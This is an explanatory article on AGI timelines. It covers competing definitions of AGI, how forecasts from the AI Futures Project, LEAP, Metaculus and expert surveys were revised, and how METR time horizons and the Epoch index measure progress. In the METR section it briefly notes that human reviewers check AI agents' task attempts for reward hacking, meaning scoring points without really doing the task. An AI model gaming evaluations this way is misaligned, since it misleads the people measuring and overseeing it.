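# When will AGI arrive? The case that progress is faster than expected, and the case that agent platforms, hardware and lower costs must come first

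## What do AGI and an AGI timeline mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, from drafting contracts to designing experiments. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach that level, or a similar but more precisely defined milestone. Published timelines range from 2027 to beyond mid-century, and some researchers think AGI is already here.

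Some forecasters think AGI is near because AI has beaten most earlier forecasts and now speeds up its own development. Others think that, besides capable models, AGI requires software that lets those models act reliably, enough computing hardware, and a lower cost of running AI. Much of this disagreement is about evidence, but a good part of it comes from people using "AGI" to mean different things or interpreting the same forecast differently.

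### How developers build and run today's systems

Modern AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules that engineers write out. Engineers set up a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. When the network gets an example wrong, a training algorithm adjusts these strengths, known as weights, to reduce the error.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build AI systems in stages. In pre-training, which takes the most computation, they run billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns to predict the next word of a passage. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In post-training,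 developers train it further on examples from a chosen field and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a check that the answer is correct. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference is running a trained model to compute a reply to a request. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps nothing from one job to the next unless its developers retrain it or the surrounding software stores notes for it.

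Inference takes more computation than it used to because many models now write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model went through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it answered "coffee bean". Bengio and colleagues report that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more training data.

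A model by itself only turns an input into an output. Developers build an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, by running a model in a loop. The model proposes a step, such as searching the web or running a program. Ordinary software carries out the step and feeds the result back to the model, which then proposes the next one. The part that runs this loop is called the harness. The harness, tools, memory, permissions, error checks and links to other systems together make up the agent platform. When an agent fails at a task, an outsider often cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or the platform.

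All of this uses compute, the amount of computation available for training, running or experimenting with AI. People in the field also use the word for the chips themselves. A company has to divide its chips among those three uses, so a popular product can leave fewer for research.

Forecasters often work with a broader quantity, effective compute, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips:

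effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Suppose a company doubles the computation in a training run, and its researchers also find a method that reaches the same ability with a quarter of the computation. Effective compute has risen eightfold, although the actual computation only doubled. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that over ten years raw compute grew by a factor of ten million, while better algorithms contributed a further factor of more than ten thousand. Together, these increased effective compute at least a hundred-billion-fold.

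The efficiency factor is less certain than the formula suggests. In the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the innovations gave small gains that were the same at any scale and came to less than tenfold overall. The larger share of progress came from changes that help more as training runs grow, so some of the gains credited to better algorithms also depend on having more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure efficiency gains: the fall in compute needed for a fixed ability, and the rise in ability at a fixed amount of compute. Both require first choosing a measure of ability.

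### Three families of AGI definition

A small group of researchers began using the term AGI in the 1990s, when talking about thinking machines could ruin a scientist's reputation. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, traces how its meaning has shifted since. Many people now confuse how general a system is with how good it is. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but only at a narrow task.

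*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions of AGI in current use. Most of the argument over dates depends on three families of definitions.

**Matching human cognitive abilities.** Under this definition, AGI is a system with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In the most developed version, researchers split intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapt psychological tests to score an AI on each. A system with a severe gap in one domain does not count as AGI, however well it scores on the others.

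One definition of AGI is a system that can do **most economically valuable work**, a phrase from OpenAI's charter. Expert surveys use a similar term, "high-level machine intelligence", which one survey defined as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. These definitions are appealing because people can observe work, but nobody has settled which tasks "most" refers to, or whether manual jobs are included.

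**Automating AI research.** The threshold here is a system that can do all or nearly all AI research and development. This work is a small part of the economy, but forecasters care about it because AI that improves AI could shorten the time until AI can do other work.

These definitions can give different answers for the same system. Suppose a system called Ledger does the work of accountants, translators, paralegals, call-centre staff and most programmers as well as a typical employee, and firms use it widely. But it cannot form lasting memories, so it starts each morning from a file of notes, and its developers retrain it every few months. Ledger is AGI by the economic definition if jobs like these make up most economically valuable work. It is not AGI by the cognitive definition, because it would fail the memory tests outright. It also could not automate AI research, because it can run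 the experiments it is given but cannot judge which ones are worth running. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about Ledger and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues note that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

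Despite this, Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, thinks the word is still useful. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers who climb into it cannot name the step at which they entered, but later they all agree that they are above it. The idea of the cloud was useful for planning in the valley, but much less useful once they were inside it. This comparison seems right, and it also explains why arguments over the definition of AGI have become sharper as the systems have improved.

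### Milestones on the way to automated research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely stopped forecasting "AGI" and forecasts narrower milestones instead. Three of them recur throughout the debate. The exact tests below come from the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

An **Automated Coder** can do all the coding at a leading AI company. A company that had one would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. To qualify, the system would have to work alone in the company as it is today, using 5% of the company's compute, and be as productive as the human coders would be without any AI.

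A **Superhuman AI Researcher** also has what the group calls research taste, which is skill in setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this level as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The system must also pass the coding test, and the research side may use only 1% of the company's compute.

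**Top-Expert-Dominating AI**, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The older wording was "at least as good as". With the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

A system that needed all of a company's chips to replace its programmers would not count as an Automated Coder, so the definition already limits computing costs. TED-AI must be able to do any tenth of those jobs on half of the country's AI compute, but it does not have to do all of them at once. It could therefore exist while hardware was still too scarce for most employers to use it. The test covers only remote work, so it excludes jobs such as plumbing and nursing.

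These definitions are much more precise than "AGI", but they are still thought experiments, because no company will dismiss its engineers to find out whether it has met one.

The milestones place mastery of AI research before mastery of everything else, but people with long timelines dispute that the second would soon follow the first, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. An automated researcher can test its ideas about AI on a computer, but to become better than the best lawyers or biologists it may need data from law and biology, which could be slow to collect. Evidence that AI research is accelerating does not settle whether mastery of other fields would soon follow. The AI Futures Project calls its own translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

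### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Journalists and readers then reduce that distribution to one number, such as the mode, which is the single most likely year, or the median, which is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened.

The two can lie years apart, as in this made-up forecast:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
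|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 12% | 38% |
| 2030 | 9% | 47% |
| 2031 | 7% | 54% |
| 2032–2035 | 18% | 72% |
| After 2035 | 28% | 100% |

The forecaster considers 2028 the most likely single year for the milestone to arrive, which makes it the mode, but thinks arrival after 2028 is nearly three times as likely as arrival by the end of that year. The cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2031, which makes 2031 the median. The median is later than the mode because the milestone cannot arrive before today, so the probability rises steeply over a few years and then spreads over decades in which funding might run out or a necessary idea might not be found. The small probabilities in those later years add up.

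Real forecasts look like this. Ord describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, made before the group's latest revision, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Summarizing the forecast as "four years" would have given the median correctly but left out this wide range.

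Confusing the most likely year with the median has already produced misleading headlines. *Introducing AI 2027*, published with the scenario in April 2025, explained that the story kept to 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, although his median had moved to 2028. When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported a dramatic delay. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that the articles had compared the old most likely year with the new model's output under median settings. Kokotajlo's median had still moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

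Forecasts also depend on conditions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear about whether it was predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody held AI back. It chose the second, so its dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible or, in the November wording, that there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown". A prediction of what will actually happen has to include the expected delay. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar added this delay using estimates from a panel at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing would delay TED-AI by a year or more, and the adjustment moved the project's median dates back by seven to nine months. The adjustment makes the convenient but probably wrong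 assumption that a slowdown is equally likely on short and long timelines.

An AGI timeline also depends on which event it dates. A capability may exist first inside the company that built it, then spread into ordinary products and workplaces, and only later affect national productivity or employment. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but reorganising a firm around a chatbot takes much more work than signing up for one.

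If human-level AI spreads slowly enough, superhuman AI may arrive before it has finished spreading. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives even odds that AI will take less than four years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs to being plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. It also expects human-level AI to take longer than that to finish spreading through the economy. On that view, some laboratories would be running superhuman systems while many offices were still learning how to use human-level ones.

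## When do forecasters expect AGI, and why do their dates differ?

Published dates for AGI run from 2027 to about 2050, and to 2116 if AI must be able to do every human job. Differences in wording explain most of the gap between 2050 and 2116, but much less of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Within that earlier range, forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and how soon an AI that is good at AI research would be good at everything else.

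### The estimates as of December 2026

The earliest dates come from people who build AI or study it full time. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also shortened his estimate this autumn, according to *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026).

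Larger groups give later dates. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has drawn nearly 2,000 responses to its AGI question. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded the combined forecast as of February 2026 in its review of the field, *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The panel answered its eighth round of questions from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

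The research project AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) since 2016, among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* contains the results of the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents.

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone and definition | Estimate | Conditions and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
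| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Sentinel (Croxton) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Previously 2031 |
| Demis Hassabis (Hunt) | October 2026 | AGI: the full cognitive range of the human brain | Two to three years, so late 2028 to late 2029 | Previously three to five years; no probabilities |
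| Metaculus users (80,000 Hours) | February 2026 | AGI: four conditions, including general robotic ability | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | Both dates two years later than a year before |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | June 2026 | AGI: a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |
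| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | June 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047 | The same |
| ESPAI respondents (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) | October 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| ESPAI respondents (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) | October 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Science continues undisrupted |

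AI Impacts published a newer round of ESPAI in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers had answered in December 2024, so their answers were almost two years old on publication, and at least one forecast was already badly out of date. The median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

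### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project publishes changes to its forecasts and the reasons for them, so readers can see what leads forecasters to revise their dates. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* in April 2025, their most likely year was still 2027, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and other team members' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about an 80% chance that events would unfold more slowly.

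The dates then moved later. Eli Lifland's median forecast for AI at the level of top experts went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, after the AI Futures Project corrected its model, and to 2035 by November. At the end of December the group released a new model that predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

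In April 2026 the forecasts reversed direction and moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. The main evidence was the evaluation group METR's measurements of the time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four.

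He also shortened the time horizon he required. He had wanted AI to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach the lower threshold about six months sooner. So a noticeable part of the revision came from his judgement of one model, not from a new measurement.

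*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which the group published in August, shortened the dates only slightly. It also added two ways to estimate when AI could take over coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and the other on how fast AI revenue grows. The group wanted alternatives to time horizons because nobody knows which one corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, then gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, all the forecasters thought 2027 likely, mainly because METR had estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic far more than they had expected.

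Estimates of the early speedup therefore drove the biggest revision in each direction. Doubts about early speedups moved the dates later in December 2025, and evidence of a large one moved them earlier eleven months later. The group deserves credit for revising both ways, since forecasters who only move towards their favourite conclusion are harder to trust. But the revisions are large. Lifland's median for AI at the level of top experts was 2035 in January 2026, and by November he and his co-authors gave it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. The next revision is likely to be substantial too, in either direction.

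### How much the wording matters

The gap between 2047 and 2116 in the researcher survey seems strange. Occupations are bundles of tasks, as 80,000 Hours points out, so machines that outperformed people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents may have imagined that people would keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, where others want a human being, or they may not have thought very hard about the question.

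Sarma and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap, which is that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question asked when all occupations would become fully *automatable*, meaning that machines could do them, whether or not any employer had bought the machines. Deployment can therefore explain the gap only if many respondents misread the question.

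Other answers in the same survey are also inconsistent. Respondents gave machines a 25% chance of outperforming people at every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. AI research is one of those tasks, so if the 25% estimate is right, the estimates for AI research are much too low.

Forecasts also change sharply between surveys. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used almost the same questions as the 2022 round, but the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts that move this much in about a year are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same milestone in different ways can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

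The headline date also depends partly on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then have to fit a smooth curve to each respondent's points and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. For example, if three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%, and either could reasonably represent the group.

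### LEAP's 2050 beside the AI Futures dates

LEAP's median of 2050 is really a later forecast than it looks. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It then asked in what year this would happen, if it happened. The median expert gave 80% to the first question, so 2050 is the midpoint only of the futures in which the panel does agree:

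chance by 2050 ≈ 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it multiplies medians from two separate questions, but 2050 is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

Panelists were also forecasting a vote, which could come years after AGI's arrival if people keep arguing about what the term means. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question about what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios for 2030. It misinterpreted the answers and had to correct its report, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. Panelists could be certain that 30% of the panel would choose the fast scenario without giving that scenario a 30% chance of happening. A critic also objected, in *A major flaw in the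 Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI. The 2026 question is better because panelists give a probability directly.

The two milestones differ in ways that partly cancel out. TED-AI requires more skill because it has to beat the top experts, while LEAP's AGI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance. (A footnote to the LEAP results gives a stricter version, with top human performance as the bar.) But LEAP's AGI must be on sale, and a company could have TED-AI internally for some time before anyone else could buy it. LEAP's AGI must also qualify in every non-physical occupation, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay its arrival.

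LEAP also limits how much the AI can cost to run. Suppose an AI can do a tax adviser's work, but running it costs $2,000 for work that would cost $100 from a person. LEAP's limit would be $500, so the cost would have to fall to a quarter. That would take two years if running costs halve every year, and six if they halve every three years. The limit could delay LEAP's AGI by several years, but a twenty-year delay would require a far more expensive AI or costs that almost stop falling. The AI Futures milestones also limit how much compute the AI may use, which narrows the difference further.

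The two forecasts also rest on different political assumptions. For its dates, AI Futures assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but allowing for the possibility of a slowdown moved its earlier medians by only seven to nine months. The LEAP panel answered before the November revision, but the two groups were already far apart that spring, when the April update put Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI around 2029 and Lifland's around 2033. Most of the gap between those dates and the 2050s must come from different beliefs about AI.

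### What people disagree about when the question is the same

Forecasters disagree even when they answer the same question, so different definitions of AGI can't be the only reason their forecasts differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that progress in the next few years could fit the advances of 2018–2024 into two years. Superforecasters gave 8%, but their figure rose to 18% in scenarios where AI was already better than human researchers at month-long research projects. Much of their scepticism therefore seems to be about whether AI will get that good.

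Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who work in the same group and use the same model, definitions and data, had median forecasts for an Automated Coder that were two years apart in April 2026. Sarma and colleagues find similar disagreements throughout the field, including among people with similar training in the same organisation.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. So people with early and late dates disagree about near-term progress too, rather than only about how much benchmarks reveal about AGI. Comparing their forecasts with actual results can show which group was closer.

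Forecasters also disagree about what happens after AI masters software. The LEAP panel's median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. Its median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups then expect roughly two decades to pass before AGI. AI Futures, by contrast, expects AI to take over programming, then AI research, then nearly everything else in quick succession. Tadepalli has countered that better AI research won't quickly supply the data needed to master law or biology.

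LEAP also asked its experts how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. They gave a 35% chance that its impact will be comparable with that of electricity, 24% with that of agriculture, and 11% with that of the rise of humans. Someone can therefore expect AI to matter as much as electricity by 2040 and still put AGI in the 2050s.

### What each kind of forecast is worth

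None of these methods has a track record on AGI, because the forecast dates have not yet passed. Sarma and colleagues' review says the field also lacks benchmarks that stay useful, an up-to-date view of what AI models can do, and independent checks on influential forecasting models. Language models drafted most of the review's text, with humans directing and fact-checking them, so its claims are worth checking against the original sources, as the case of "automatable" occupations suggests.

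Broad surveys of researchers are the least affected by selection bias, because anyone who publishes at the right conferences can receive the questionnaire, including people with no stake in AGI and no strong opinion about it. But people who are good at designing algorithms aren't necessarily good at predicting a whole field, and the inconsistent answers above look like quick guesses from busy people. Their guesses also tend to fall near the middle of the century. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll, first published in 2014, in which the median respondent gave even odds by about 2040–2050, using an easier definition. The LEAP experts' answer of 2050 is hardly different, even though it came twelve years later and after the boom in language models. This similarity could reflect steady judgement, but mid-century may just be the default answer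 for people who have no idea.

A standing panel such as LEAP can follow the same people over time. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered its question about AI's impact, and the superforecasters raised their expectations about twice as much as the experts did. Superforecasters have shown their skill mostly by predicting political and economic events months or a few years ahead, and that skill may not carry over to a technology without precedent. Todd found that superforecasters were among the groups that most underestimated AI progress since early 2025.

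Metaculus has the advantage of constant updating. Its median date was 50 years away in 2020 and has moved a great deal since. 80,000 Hours suspects that the site's AGI question attracts people who are unusually enthusiastic about AI, and thinks its definition is too strict in some ways and too loose in others. The definition requires general robotic ability, which could delay the date until long after AI can do most remote jobs. But it doesn't mention long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system might satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

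Models based on computing power start from better-supported assumptions. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in compute follow from the economics of hardware, that investors are making informed bets with their own money, and that performance has risen fairly regularly with scale. As of early 2026, these models put AGI in the 2030s. Their weak point is the conversion from compute into ability, because the modeller has to decide how much compute is enough for AGI. Sarma and colleagues want people independent of the AI companies to test these models as rigorously as climate models are tested.

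They also find it encouraging that surveys, markets and compute models, which they treat as independent methods, have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they really were independent, because forecasters draw on some of the same data and on one another's views. The AI Futures Project counts the confidence of researchers at AI companies as some evidence for early dates. LEAP asks its panel about METR's time horizons, which are also a main input to the AI Futures model. Todd, who writes about timelines for a wide audience, sits on the LEAP panel.

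In the post announcing their November dates, the AI Futures forecasters also called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and early dates make that case more urgent. But in 2025 they publicly moved their dates later, even though this was embarrassing because their scenario had 2027 in its title.

Company leaders have the most obvious conflict of interest, because predicting AGI soon helps them raise money. They are also self-selected, since few people who thought AGI was a century away would have spent their careers trying to build it. But they see unreleased models before anyone else, and by Todd's scoring their recent forecasts have been only a little too optimistic. 80,000 Hours guesses that progress will be slower than the leaders expect, perhaps by just a few years, while most people adjust the leaders' dates by much more.

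The same problem affects their employees. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers may know something the academics don't, or people who already believed in rapid progress may have been more likely to join the companies. Interviews alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Despite their disagreement about growth, 20 of the 25, including researchers from both groups, named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

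## Has AI progressed faster than forecasters expected?

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI in 2030 or 2050 yet, but many of the same forecasters also predicted what AI would do by 2025 or 2026. Most of them underestimated its progress, especially in mathematics and programming. The main exceptions are those who expected AI to take over more ordinary work than it has.

Scoring these predictions requires a measure of progress that stays useful after models get nearly every question on a benchmark right. Forecasters mostly use METR's time horizon, which expresses task difficulty in human working hours, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

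### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people on it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

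An AI agent then tries each task six times, in a harness that METR chose and adjusted on a small, separate set of tasks. Software scores the attempts, and human reviewers check suspicious ones for reward hacking, in which an AI gets the points without really doing the task.

METR then fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task. A simple way to write this curve is:

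chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the AI's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). An AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours if β were 1, but half an hour if β were 0.5.

A model's success rate can fall very gradually as tasks get longer, so its 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) gives it an 80% horizon of only about one hour. The 80% figure therefore matters much more to someone who needs dependable work, even though the 50% figure gets most of the attention.

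A two-hour time horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

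The human times are also for people new to a project. Someone who already knows the project could often finish sooner, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

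### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's current estimates put the time horizon of GPT-4, from March 2023, at under four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes that November. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated these estimates using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, compared with a bit more than threefold under the seven-month doubling that METR first reported.

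The speed depends on which years and which tasks METR includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared an older set of 170 tasks with a newer set of 228:

| Models included | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row uses the older estimates for models before 2023 in both columns. In the other rows, progress looks faster on the newer tasks because those tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised them for recent models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. But the doubling time gets shorter in later years on both sets of tasks, so the change of tasks can't explain the whole acceleration.

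The time horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend across models. In the newer task set, only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest were estimates. METR warned in May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours measured on that set were unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates.

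This uncertainty affects the doubling time less. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if better testers did METR's harder tasks, because the times for long tasks would then be too short compared with the rest.

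Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed that easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, which makes progress in those years look faster than it was. This can't explain the growth since then, which was all above that range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, a doubling time of a little under four months.

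### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the test for acceleration

A model that gets 30% on a hard benchmark may be better than one that gets 90% on an easy benchmark. The ECI deals with this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, on one scale. It combines 37 benchmarks, Todd writes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the equation for a similar index that it built from mathematics questions:

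chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this equation, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, that chance rises to 73% when the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above. Epoch AI then rescales the results to match the ECI, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

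The index is useful for comparing the speed of progress in different periods. Its scores have no natural zero, so it isn't meaningful to call GPT-5 "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no point on the scale corresponds to AGI.

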